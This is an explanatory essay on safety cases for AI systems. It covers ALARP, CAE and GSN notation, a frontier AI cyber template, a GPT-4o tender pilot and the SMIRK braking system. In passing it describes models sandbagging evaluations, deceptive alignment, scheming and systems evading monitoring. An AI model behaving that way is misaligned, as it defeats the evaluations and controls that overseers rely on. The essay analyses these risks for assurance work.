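# Safety cases for AI systems: what practical assurance requires beyond simplified examples

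## What is a safety case, and why did AI developers adopt the idea?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. In Britain, operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms must write one, and the armed forces ask equipment suppliers for one. Safety cases are part of what engineers call *assurance*, the wider work of producing justified confidence in a system's safety. In 2024, researchers began to apply safety cases to frontier AI, the general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable of the day. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a research programme on them.

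### The definition, part by part

Much of the AI literature starts from the definition of a safety case in the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), a standard for British defence contractors. It defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe "for a given ...". Older issues of the standard used "operating environment", and AI authors often quote that version.

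The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the conclusion. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, distinguish it from a collection of relevant information and from a checklist of good practices. Its conclusion must be about an outcome, that the system is safe enough. A developer that has run every test in its own safety policy has shown that it followed the policy, but it must still explain why following the policy keeps the risk acceptable. A reviewer starts by presuming that the system is unsafe, then checks whether the smaller claims, if true, are enough to establish the main one, and whether the evidence supports each of them.

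*Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the Ministry of Defence's online safety guidance, ASEMS, allows factual, historical, analytical and test information as evidence, as well as expert judgement. The ministry wants the evidence to be diverse so that an error in one item does not undermine the whole argument. It also expects contractors to use methods that can find counter-evidence, its term for findings that could refute a safety claim. The material may be held in many places, and a shorter safety case report summarises it for decision-makers.

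The application is what people will use the system for, and the operating environment consists of the outside conditions that act on it. For frontier AI, according to Buhl and colleagues, the environment includes who can access the model and how. A company that serves a model from its own computers can watch for misuse and cut off an account. It can do neither once anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so developers cannot simply reuse a safety case for the first arrangement in the second. After an ordinary AI release, millions of people may also put one model to open-ended uses, and nobody can examine every scenario. Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers may have to write cases for specific applications instead of for general release.

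### Hazard, risk and "as low as reasonably practicable"

The word "safe" in the definition allows for some risk. The Ministry of Defence defines it as freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm, which leaves open how much harm is acceptable and who decides.

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as water on a staircase, an example given in *ALARP "at a glance"* by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity, which here means how likely someone is to slip and how badly they would be hurt. If the building's manager dries the stairs and fits a handrail, the risk that remains is the residual risk. The duty holder, the person or organisation responsible for the system's safety, must accept the residual risk. In an ordinary workplace the duty holder is usually the employer, while in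 the armed forces it is an individual who is legally accountable for the safe operation of the systems in their area. A contractor may write the safety case, but only the duty holder can judge that the residual risk is acceptable.

British duty holders must normally reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The court weighed the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner could leave out a precaution only by showing that this sacrifice was in "gross disproportion" to the risk. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150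 people would plainly be proportionate.

For cases in between, HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* has a worked example. An explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. Analysts put its probability at 1 in 100,000 per year, and the plant will run for 25 years. At 2003 values HSE counts each death prevented as worth £1,336,800, so the benefit of preventing the deaths is:

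20 × £1,336,800 × 0.00001 per year × 25 years = £6,684

The same calculation for the injuries brings the total to £9,283. The figure is small because the accident is so unlikely. Under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a company would refuse to spend more than that. ALARP requires it to spend more, until the cost divided by the benefit exceeds a "disproportion factor". HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely here, so the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000 to remove the risk.

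No formula sets the factor, but HSE cites a rule of thumb from its submission to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which put it at up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. HSE disregards the duty holder's ability to pay. Where several options pass the test, the duty holder should take the one with the lowest residual risk. The duty holder cannot use cost to justify a risk that is intolerable to begin with.

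HSE explains that in the great majority of cases, inspectors compare a company's precautions with established good practice instead of using this arithmetic. A new technology may have no established good practice. The duty holder then follows existing practice where it applies and weighs each further precaution from first principles. This is harder for a developer of a new kind of AI system than for the owner of the chemical plant, because the calculation needs an accident rate and a new system has no accident record from which to estimate one.

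### How to read the diagrams

Engineers often draw the argument of a safety case as a tree of boxes. The AI literature uses two notations: Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Suppose that a library wants to show that its front steps are safe in the rain. Four boxes, from top to bottom, will do:

| What the box contains | Name in CAE | Name in GSN |
|---|---|---|
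| The front steps are acceptably safe for visitors on wet days | Claim | Goal |
| Rain adds one hazard, slipping, so it is enough to show that slipping is unlikely | Argument | Strategy |
| Visitors are unlikely to slip on the wet steps | Subclaim | Subgoal |
| Report of a grip test on the wet steps | Evidence | Solution |

Each box gives a reason to believe the one above it. The second box is easy to overlook, but a critic should check it first. Someone could accept the grip test in full and still object that rain adds a hazard the test didn't measure, because people hurry and their umbrellas hide the steps.

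The notations differ in small ways. CAE calls for a stated argument at every link, so a complete version would have another box above the test report, explaining why the result holds for worn steps and for the shoes visitors wear. In GSN, the evidence can attach directly to a goal, and a box at the side records the context, such as "public entrance, no ice". Where one system depends on another, ASEMS's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* suggests recording the dependence as an assumption, which for the library might be that the outside lights work. In CAE, "argument" means a single link, while Buhl and colleagues follow GSN usage and apply the word to the whole hierarchy of claims.

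### From rules to goals

Safety cases entered British regulation through the nuclear industry. A fire at the Windscale plutonium works in 1957 led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate (*UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, Nuclear Engineering International). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the safety case to 1965. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) now enforces licences that require site operators to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and to review their cases periodically.

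Most other industries still worked to prescriptive rules. The government specified what a guard rail or a ventilation system had to be like, and inspectors checked that it complied. In 1972 a committee under Lord Robens reported that this worked poorly. According to *Reflections on Robens*, History of OSH's account of the report and its legacy, new regulations took an average of five years to go from first draft to law, and one took fifteen. In five out of six accidents that factory inspectors learned of, nobody had broken a specific rule. This second finding was more damaging, because even perfect compliance would have left the causes of most accidents untouched. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 instead placed general duties on employers, to be met as far as was "reasonably practicable".

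On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, killing 165 of the 226 people on board and two from a rescue vessel. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, later said that the operator had made no systematic assessment of the hazards and had "merely relied on a qualitative opinion". *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned*, in the Press and Journal, quotes him calling this "a dangerously superficial approach". The first explosion wrecked the emergency valves and water-spray system on which the operator had relied. Cullen made 106 recommendations. FABIG's *Piper Alpha Platform, North Sea, UK, 06 July 1988* records that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) took over offshore safety from the Department of Energy in 1991, and that regulations introduced in 1992 required operators to submit safety cases.

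Under this approach, the regulator sets a goal, and the operator chooses how to meet it and must show that the chosen means are sufficient. HSE says this leaves room for innovation but concedes that it requires both the company and the inspector to exercise judgement.

### Why AI developers took it up in 2024

AI developers had no established set of safety rules to move away from. A lift manufacturer can show that a design complies with a recognised standard, but in 2024 there was no agreed standard for when a frontier model was safe enough to release. Experts had little confidence that any particular list of precautions would reliably reduce the risk, and the systems were changing too quickly for anyone to write such a list in time.

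Early that year, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed using safety cases to justify the safety of advanced AI. In a passage that Feakins and colleagues quote, they describe a "structured rationale" that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting, and point to the method's use in six British industries. They also sorted the arguments into four types. A developer might argue that a model lacks the capability to do serious harm (inability), that measures around it prevent the harm (control), that it would reliably avoid causing harm even though it could (trustworthiness), or that other AI systems have verified its safety (deference). A goal-based approach suits a changing technology because the developer can change the argument while keeping the same goal of acceptable risk. For example, if tests showed that a model was too weak to help with a cyberattack but a stronger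 model passes them, the developer can no longer use those tests to argue inability and needs a different argument.

AISI, then named the AI Safety Institute, made the same point in an August 2024 post that other papers cite under the name of the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Developers were taking different approaches in a fast-moving field, and a safety case could fit each developer's technology and way of releasing it. AISI judged that the models of the time lacked the capabilities needed for some severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so capability tests were enough to rule those risks out. It did not think anyone could yet write a full safety case for much more advanced models, so it planned to publish sketches, which outline possible cases to explore an argument but do not support a real decision. Researchers disagreed widely about which safety methods would work,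 and AISI saw this as a reason to begin, because a detailed public argument gives critics something specific to examine.

Buhl and colleagues made the fullest argument for adopting safety cases in October 2024. They argue that writing out its reasoning helps a company find gaps in it and see what else must change when a safeguard fails. Safety cases also cover something missing from companies' safety frameworks, the policies that set out which dangerous capabilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. A framework covers all of a company's frontier models, whereas a safety case concerns one system and has to justify the framework's assumptions, including the choice of danger thresholds. Sixteen companies had promised to publish such frameworks. By February 2025 more than eleven had appeared, according to *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*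 by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, which presents safety cases as a way to carry out those policies.

Buhl and colleagues compare safety cases with specific rules as ways for governments to regulate AI. They argue that rules would be hard to write and soon out of date, and that the burden of proof should fall on developers, who know more about their systems than regulators do. The developers are also few and rich enough to afford the cost. But they also warn that safety cases may be long, technical and partly secret. Different reviewers may reach different verdicts, a poor case may sometimes pass, and officials may come to depend on the industry for their knowledge. Buhl and colleagues therefore recommend rules for the better-understood risks and safety cases at the frontier, where they would help regulators find the practices that later become rules. They also advise decision-makers not to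 rely on safety cases until the methods are more robust.

That caution deserves more weight than enthusiasts gave it in 2024. The uncertainty that makes rules hard to write also makes a safety case hard to judge. HSE's inspectors can apply a flexible test because they usually have established good practice to compare a case with, whereas a reviewer of a frontier AI case has very little.

Clymer's group and Buhl's both recommend safety cases partly because safety-critical industries use them. Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety assurance, object that this reason holds only if AI developers also adopt those industries' methods. They point out that aerospace engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions made throughout its development, and that test flights are only one part of the argument. Much of the work on AI safety cases has focused on the moment of release and on whether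 tests find problems. Buhl and colleagues describe a safety case that starts with the design and continues through later updates, but Feakins and colleagues find that description brief and say the wider literature covers the subject even less. They argue that developers who do not adopt the methods should find another name for the evidence they present at release.

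## What do simplified AI examples show, and what do they omit?

Most safety cases that researchers have published for frontier AI are sketches or templates. A template is a reusable argument structure with blanks for the details of a particular system. One of the most detailed, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), sets out how a developer could argue that a model is too weak at hacking to create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The group came from AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Their AI system is hypothetical, so the template has places for test results but contains none.

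### The cyber template, claim by claim

Goemans and colleagues use CAE notation and make an inability argument, meaning that the system could not do the harm even without safeguards. They chose this type because it was the simplest and best understood, and because developers in 2024 mostly relied on it, often without spelling it out. The main line of the argument runs from a broad claim down to test results:

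1. Releasing the system creates no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. It creates none through conventional attacks, which use techniques that security experts already know. (A separate branch deals with novel attacks.)
3. It cannot bring a person with some technical skill, but little knowledge of security, up to the level of a junior security professional at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure.
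4. It scores below a set threshold on practice tasks that stand in for such attacks.
5. The scores are a fair measure of what it can do.

A full safety case would start with the broader claim that the system is safe overall. It would need parallel branches for other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and a reason to think that several acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one. Goemans and colleagues leave all this out of scope. They also leave open how much cyber risk counts as "unacceptable" in their top claim. In their view, nobody could yet reliably connect test scores to a numerical risk limit, and someone outside the safety case has to set that limit after weighing the system's benefits.

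The developer turns the general category of conventional attacks into something testable by writing risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. The attacker in the worked example is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, with a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks to work. The next level up is a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience. The system gives "uplift" if it enables an attacker to perform like someone at a higher level. The developer must test at least the easiest combinations, on the reasoning that a system too weak to help with a basic attack is unlikely to help with a sophisticated one.

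Much of the argument depends on that reasoning, which is open to doubt. A half-correct answer about a software flaw may save an expert a week of work even if it is useless to a beginner. The definition of uplift also doesn't count the case where an expert uses the system to attack ten times as many targets, because the expert's skill level stays the same. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this second gap and list the volume of attacks and AI systems that attack on their own as subjects for further research. They add that governments keep some attack methods secret, so a developer's list of risk models may be incomplete.

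Developers cannot safely test a model on a working power grid, so they use proxy tasks, which are practical to run and should predict performance on the real task. The template uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. A computer can mark them, because the solver either finds the string or does not. One set covers discovering weaknesses and another covers exploiting them.

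The developer then has to defend both the tasks and the pass mark. To set the pass mark, evaluators need to know how people at each skill level score using only internet search. Suppose, with invented numbers, that non-experts solve 10% of the tasks and apprentices solve 40%. The developer would have to show that non-experts who use the system score below 40%. Such baselines are hard to measure because study volunteers may be less determined than real attackers. Evaluators may also be tempted to choose tasks on which the system does badly, since a low score supports release. Goemans and colleagues suggest that outsiders check the choice of tasks.

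Evaluators can have the model attempt the tasks alone, have a person give it hints, or run a randomised trial that measures how much it helps human participants. In each case, a low score may only mean that the evaluators did not elicit the model's best performance. They can improve its performance with better prompts, tools such as a web browser, or fine-tuning, which means training it further on examples of the task done well. How hard they must try depends on the attacker assumed in the risk model. Even a thorough effort may not match what a state could achieve by training the model on a private collection of software flaws.

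A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought 2024 models were very unlikely to be capable of this. Their main safeguard is fine-tuning, because they argue that a model could not keep hiding an ability through that training without a sudden jump in its capabilities. They concede that fine-tuning can fail if the training examples are poor.

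CAE treats such objections as defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. Goemans and colleagues record defeaters throughout, suggest answers to some and leave the rest for whoever writes the full case. At three points, they also assume without evidence that their lists are complete. One of these assumptions is true by definition, since every attack is either conventional or novel. The other two could be false. One is that only the tasks and the pass mark determine whether the tests are adequate, and the other is that lack of effort and sandbagging are the only important reasons a model might be underestimated. They call uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge" for frontier AI safety cases.

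### The other kinds of argument

The template covers one of the four types of argument that Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish. Each type has its own weak point:

- An inability argument fails if users find better ways to draw out the system's abilities than the testers did.
- A control argument, which relies on measures such as monitoring, fails if the system or a user finds a way around them that the testers missed.
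- A trustworthiness argument, which relies on the system's good behaviour, fails if conditions after release differ from the tests, or if a rare input sets off bad behaviour.
- A deference argument, which relies on the judgement of AI advisers, fails unless someone has first shown that the advisers are trustworthy.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as their systems become more powerful. The inability argument is thus the easiest to write and the first that will stop working. The other types are less ready for use. Clymer and colleagues rated example arguments on how soon a developer could make them, how much confidence they could give and whether they would still work for very powerful systems. None received full marks on all three.

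### A template with the blanks filled in

A later project covers many more kinds of AI system and includes an example with numbers. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and built a library of reusable parts from them. Most of the authors work at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency. They sort claims, arguments and evidence into types, then combine them into four patterns for situations that come up repeatedly:

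- testing keeps revealing new hazards;
- nobody knows the right answers, so the developer compares the system with an existing process;
- the system keeps changing;
- the system has to meet several numerical limits, which may conflict.

The review found three common weaknesses. Authors often claimed that a system was no worse than some baseline without establishing how safe the baseline was or how large a difference would matter. Many did not say how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence was. At most 10% of the studies connected their claims to monitoring and management after release.

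Lee and colleagues tried out the second pattern on a pilot system for evaluating government tenders. Normally, two people score each supplier's bid independently and then settle their differences. In the pilot, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaces one of them. The designers did not train it on past decisions, because it might then have agreed with human reviewers merely by imitating them. They gave it the bid and the scoring rules in the prompt instead. Since no bid has a definitively correct score, the top claim is comparative: the new process is "at least as safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one. To turn the pattern into an argument about this system, Lee and colleagues had to supply the following:

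| Blank in the pattern | What they filled in |
|---|---|
| System | One human reviewer working with GPT-4o |
| Comparator | Two human reviewers |
| Measure | Inconsistency between the two reviewers |
| Test set | 200 synthetic tenders, prepared with past scoring rules |
| Acceptance limit | 5%, at 95% confidence |
| Result | 2.8% inconsistency with the AI reviewer, 3.0% without |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the government can safely adopt the process, but their numbers support a weaker conclusion. They introduce the 5% limit as a tolerance for the difference between the two processes, then compare it with 2.8%, which is the new process's own rate. A tolerance of five percentage points above the human rate would allow inconsistency to rise from 3% to 8%. A 5% ceiling on the rate itself is stricter, and 200 tenders may be too few to show that the process meets it. Lee and colleagues give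 no formula for inconsistency, but if it is similar to the share of tenders on which reviewers disagree, the 95% Wilson confidence interval around 2.8% is about 1.3% to 6.1%. On the same assumption, the 0.2-point advantage over human reviewers amounts to less than half a tender.

The measure is also much narrower than the claim. Lee and colleagues define risk across nine dimensions, including security, fairness and privacy, but report a figure only for consistency. Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong, for instance if they share a preference for long, well-written bids. The argument also treats the human process as an accepted standard without evidence that it was fair or accurate, a weakness Lee and colleagues had found in other studies. Their result is better read as showing that the AI-assisted process was about as consistent as the human one on synthetic tenders.

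Even so, the example's numbers make it easier to examine than the cyber template, whose pass mark nobody can yet challenge on specifics. A procurement official could ask why the limit is 5% and not 3%, or demand a trial on real bids.

### What safety engineers object to

Feakins and colleagues criticize AI safety cases, including the cyber template, for concentrating on release and on whether tests find problems. The template fits this description because its main branch uses a model's poor test performance as evidence of low risk, and a footnote restricts it to deployment decisions.

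A safety case should also cover decisions made earlier in development. A developer might remove information about weapons from the training data or change its training methods. Before building a new kind of model, the developer's managers might consider whether the design would make the model's reasoning harder to inspect. The cyber template includes none of this. The omission matters less for an inability argument than for the other types, because a model that truly cannot hack poses no hacking risk, however it was built. But the training record would still help evaluators decide where to look for hidden abilities. The record matters far more for a trustworthiness argument, since the developer has to explain why good behaviour in tests will continue elsewhere.

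On a related point, Feakins and colleagues disagree with *Safety Cases*, the AISI paper by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues (not Clymer's paper with the same short title). They read it as implying that arguments about a developer's organisation and culture matter only for systems with low capabilities. They think the reverse is more plausible, because the more a system can do, the more depends on the people running it.

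Feakins and colleagues also find the hazards poorly defined. Clymer and colleagues concentrate on catastrophes, and Feakins and colleagues ask whether a system that has learned the wrong goal is a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage. This is partly a misreading, because whoever uses the framework is supposed to choose the level of severity. Feakins and colleagues quote the definition of catastrophe as devastation of a "specific severity", but Clymer and colleagues wrote "specified severity" and gave billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths as examples.

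The objection still has some force, because the choice determines what gets left out. Feakins and colleagues point to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which could cause psychological harm without causing a catastrophe. The cyber template has a different problem. It defines cyber risk broadly, including damage to health, property and people's rights, but follows only one risk model all the way down to tests. The template says developers should identify the other risk models comprehensively and mentions established methods of hazard analysis, but it does not carry out such an analysis.

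### Checking the missing argument

The most specific objection, from Feakins and colleagues, is that claim C2.2 in the template rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. C2.2 is the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

Goemans and colleagues support their claim about novel attacks with three items: evidence that the developer will monitor for new kinds of attack, a procedure for revising the safety case if it finds one, and an emergency procedure for taking the system offline. The accompanying text explains that they turned to monitoring because a developer may be unable to foresee novel attacks and so cannot test for them. But the structured argument doesn't explain why the three items are enough. Under the paper's own account of Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), arguments should show how the evidence supports the claims.

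The missing step is more than a problem of notation. The claim is that the system poses no risk of novel attacks, but all three items concern what the developer will do once such a risk appears. To connect them, the developer would have to argue that it will notice every serious attack and stop it before it does unacceptable harm. Goemans and colleagues cast doubt on this in their own list of defeaters, noting that the harm could come faster than anyone can respond and that a company has strong incentives not to shut down its product. If the developer has published the model's weights, it cannot effectively take the model offline.

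This branch depends on how well the developer responds, not on what the model cannot do, so it is not really an inability argument either. A reader who saw only the template's title could easily miss this change. As with C2.2, Goemans and colleagues support their choice of test methods directly with expert opinion.

The critics' own example has similar gaps. Feakins and colleagues drew a GSN diagram whose top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They develop two hazardous events under that goal. In the first, the system gives users information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing different ones. For both, the diagram has goals for development, deployment and the period after release, so it does include the stage they found missing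 from other work.

The example from Feakins and colleagues does not describe an actual system. They took the evidence from published research on various models and methods, and put placeholders where the results should be. One box refers to an "X% decrease" in harmful output after a developer filters the training data. The setting is also a placeholder, and the suggested options include critical transport infrastructure and public access over the internet. A developer would need very different safety cases for those two settings.

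The diagram also attaches evidence directly to goals. GSN permits this, so the critics followed their notation's rules, unlike Goemans and colleagues, who broke those of CAE. But the reader still needs a reason to believe that an X% decrease leaves an acceptable amount of harmful output, and replacing X with a real number would not provide that reason. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that reduced the risk of scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own aims) from over 10% to under 1%. To use this result for another model, a developer would have to argue that the reduction carries over and that the remaining risk is tolerable.

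### What the sketches are for

The AI sketches were not written to justify releasing anything. Goemans and colleagues call their template a proof of concept and warn that some of its claims could turn out to be false. Buhl and colleagues included a short sketch in their 2024 paper only as an illustration, and did not claim that such a case "would be sufficient or sound, even for near-term systems". Hilton and colleagues list open research questions about how to write and use safety cases. According to Feakins and colleagues, these include basic ones such as which notation to use and what the top-level goal should be.

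On this view, a sketch succeeds if it exposes gaps, and the cyber template exposed several. Goemans and colleagues found that they lacked reliable data on how much AI helps human attackers, and had no systematic way to rank defeaters or decide which ones needed an answer. They also noticed that they had treated each claim as simply true or false, whereas a developer would have some degree of confidence in it. Small doubts about individual claims add up. If an argument needs five independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the probability that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

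The defence is a good one for research purposes. Feakins and colleagues could identify the fault in C2.2 because Goemans and colleagues had written the claim down, numbered it and listed its support. In an ordinary report of test scores, the same assumption about novel attacks would probably have gone unstated.

It is a weaker defence of omissions that the authors barely mention, such as the development decisions that the cyber template confines to a footnote. And it offers no protection to anyone who uses an example to support a real decision, as Lee and colleagues did when they recommended adopting the tender system. The distinction is becoming more important as companies publish arguments about their own models, as Google DeepMind has done. Someone deciding whether to release or adopt a system would need considerably more than the examples provide:

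| | What the examples contain | What a decision needs |
|---|---|---|
| System | A hypothetical model, or a named one with little detail | The exact version, with its tools and safeguards |
| Setting | A blank, or a few possibilities | Who will use the system, for what and with what access |
| Acceptable risk | The word "unacceptable", or a limit without a stated basis | A limit, the reasons for it and the name of whoever set it |
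| Hazards | One or two in detail | A full list, with grounds for thinking it complete |
| Test results | Placeholders, or results on synthetic cases | Results for this system, with their uncertainty |
| Reasoning | Some steps missing or present only in the surrounding text | A stated reason why each piece of evidence is enough |
| Defeaters | A list, with many unanswered | An answer to each, or an explicit decision to accept the doubt |
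| Development | A footnote, or placeholders | Records of the choices that created or reduced each hazard |
| Changes after release | A proposal to monitor and revise | Set conditions for a new review, and someone obliged to act on them |
| Approval | No named person | A duty holder who can accept the residual risk or refuse it |

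## What does a full safety case for a working AI system contain?

Car engineers have published safety cases that contain much of what the frontier AI examples leave out. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for SMIRK, an experimental system that brakes a car that is about to hit a pedestrian. Outsiders can check the case in detail because the team also published the source code, the test reports and 185 gigabytes of images. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its makers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

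### One requirement, from the car to the test results

SMIRK has a radar and a camera. When the radar detects an object that the car will hit within four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. A "safety cage" then checks the finding, mainly with a second network that has learned to compress and rebuild the training images. This network rebuilds unfamiliar images poorly, so a large error suggests that the object is unlike anything in the training data. SMIRK brakes only if the first network finds a pedestrian and the safety cage accepts the image.

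The team kept the operational design domain, the specified conditions in which the system is meant to operate, as simple as it could. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stays upright and moves in a straight line. A safety case for these conditions does not support conclusions about driving at night or on a crowded street.

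In a workshop, the team identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could be fatal, although the driver could still brake. It might also brake for no reason (ghost braking), which could also be fatal and which the driver could not counteract. One requirement for the whole system covers both hazards: SMIRK must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

The team then turned that sentence into measurable requirements. The "if" became a requirement to recognise pedestrians whenever the radar indicates a collision less than four seconds away. The "only if" became a requirement to reject objects that do not resemble the training data. More detailed requirements set numerical limits. For example, the system may miss a pedestrian in at most 7% of images taken within 50 metres. A single miss need not matter because the camera supplies ten images per second,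 so another requirement limits repeated misses. In 99% of sequences of five images, the system may miss the pedestrian no more than once.

These limits are the weakest part of the chain. Borg and colleagues checked the four-second threshold against braking distances, but they took their main accuracy target, 93%, from an illustrative example in published guidance and adapted other limits from earlier research. They never give an acceptable collision rate, so a reader cannot tell why missing 7% of images is tolerable and missing 10% is not.

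The measurable requirements determined what data the team needed. SMIRK must recognise pedestrians near and far, so the images had to cover distances from 10 to 100 metres, as well as different walking speeds and viewing angles. The team put each of the simulator's eight human figures through 616 scenarios, 4,928 in all. Another 100 scenarios used cones, cubes and other shapes to try to provoke ghost braking.

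The team kept some figures out of training altogether. The network learned from three of them, and its developers tested it on two others. The last three, a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker, appeared only in the final tests. Engineers from Infotiv, a company that had taken no part in developing the model, led those tests:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
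|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian correctly located, within 80 m | At least 93% of images | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrian missed, within 50 m | At most 7% of images | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Two or more misses in five images, within 80 m | At most 1% of sequences as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK also had to place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position, and its largest error was 12.8 centimetres.

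Neither version of SMIRK, with or without its safety cage, met every requirement as written, although Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met them all. The written requirement limits repeated misses to 1% of sequences, but the results table applies a limit of 3%. With the cage, SMIRK had repeated misses in 2.3% of sequences. Without it, SMIRK met the 1% limit but produced too many false detections.

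The safety cage also made SMIRK much worse at detecting one kind of pedestrian. With the cage, SMIRK missed the construction worker in 2,600 of about 69,000 images, up from 54. Misses of the businesswoman rose only from 74 to 87. The worker accounts for 92% of the misses the cage added, probably because he looked unlike the people in the training images. In operation, once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it. The team had listed road workers among the pedestrians it expected SMIRK to encounter, but it did not include this problem in its log of known errors. The log covers partly hidden pedestrians, distant children and the cage's unreliability at close range.

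Results on single images cannot show whether the car stops in time, so the team also tested the complete system. It identified 2,430 combinations of conditions such as the pedestrian's speed and starting point, then chose 25 scenarios that together covered every pair of conditions. SMIRK braked in all 25 but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second (58 km/h), and the car had barely slowed when it hit them. Both runs counted as passes because the requirement was to brake, not to prevent every collision. SMIRK did not brake for any of the shapes.

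The last part of the argument concerns the system in use. If the safety cage rejects an image, SMIRK leaves the driver in control. This is a reasonable fallback for a driver-assistance system, but it would not work in a driverless car.

Nobody formally accepted the remaining risk. The companies involved were reluctant to be named in anything that might suggest legal liability, so the team removed most of the information about who had contributed what. This does little harm in a simulator, but in a real car a duty holder would have to decide whether less ghost braking justified detecting fewer construction workers.

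### AMLAS, the method behind SMIRK

SMIRK's developers followed a method from the University of York, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. It has six stages, and developers return to earlier ones when a test exposes a problem. Each stage ends with a written argument, based on a GSN template, that explains why the work is sufficient. The stages also produce the following:

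| Stage | What the developers do | What they must produce |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which of the system's safety requirements the machine-learned component must meet | Safety requirements for the component |
| 2. Safety requirements | Make those requirements measurable and check that they keep the original intent | Machine-learning safety requirements; results of the check |
| 3. Data management | Specify, collect and check the data | Data requirements and a report justifying them; separate data for development, internal testing and verification; a log of how the team generated the data; results of the checks |
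| 4. Model learning | Train candidate models and choose one | The model; a log of development decisions; internal test results |
| 5. Model verification | Test the model independently on unseen data, or prove some of its properties mathematically | Verification results; a log of the methods and of how the team kept the data separate |
| 6. Model deployment | Build the model into the system and test them together | A log of erroneous behaviour; integration test results |

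A complete set has 34 items, counting inputs such as a description of the operating environment. Borg and colleagues found that even their very restricted system needed a large safety case.

In the second stage, developers need more than an accuracy target, because some errors are more dangerous than others. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that misreads a 40 mph speed limit. Reading it as 70 is far worse than reading it as 30, but a simple accuracy score counts both errors equally. Developers must also set requirements for robustness, meaning performance when conditions differ from those in the training data.

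The development logs contain much of what Feakins and colleagues found missing from frontier AI safety cases. SMIRK's log, for example, records that the team chose the network's detection threshold to keep false detections within the limit on the development images. A reviewer can compare this with the final tests, where the network alone produced twice as many false detections as the limit allowed, and see that the threshold worked less well on new images. The team also had a documented reason for adding the safety cage.

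Verification under AMLAS should be harsher than SMIRK's was. Hawkins and colleagues want those who gather verification data to look for realistic ways to make the model fail, especially in difficult combinations of conditions. They also want the data hidden from developers, because a team that knows the test cases may fix those cases without fixing the general weakness. Infotiv's independence met the second aim. But the final images came from the same simulated scenarios as the training images, with different figures and shapes, so they did not test SMIRK under unfamiliar conditions.

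AMLAS covers only the machine-learned component. It assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct, so a wider safety case must justify them. A complete argument also needs evidence that the component remains safe in use, for which Hawkins and colleagues refer readers to other guidance. They wrote AMLAS mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers before deployment. It therefore suits a pedestrian detector much better than a language model, which learns mainly by predicting text and then performs tasks that its developers may never have considered.

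### What driverless-vehicle companies have published

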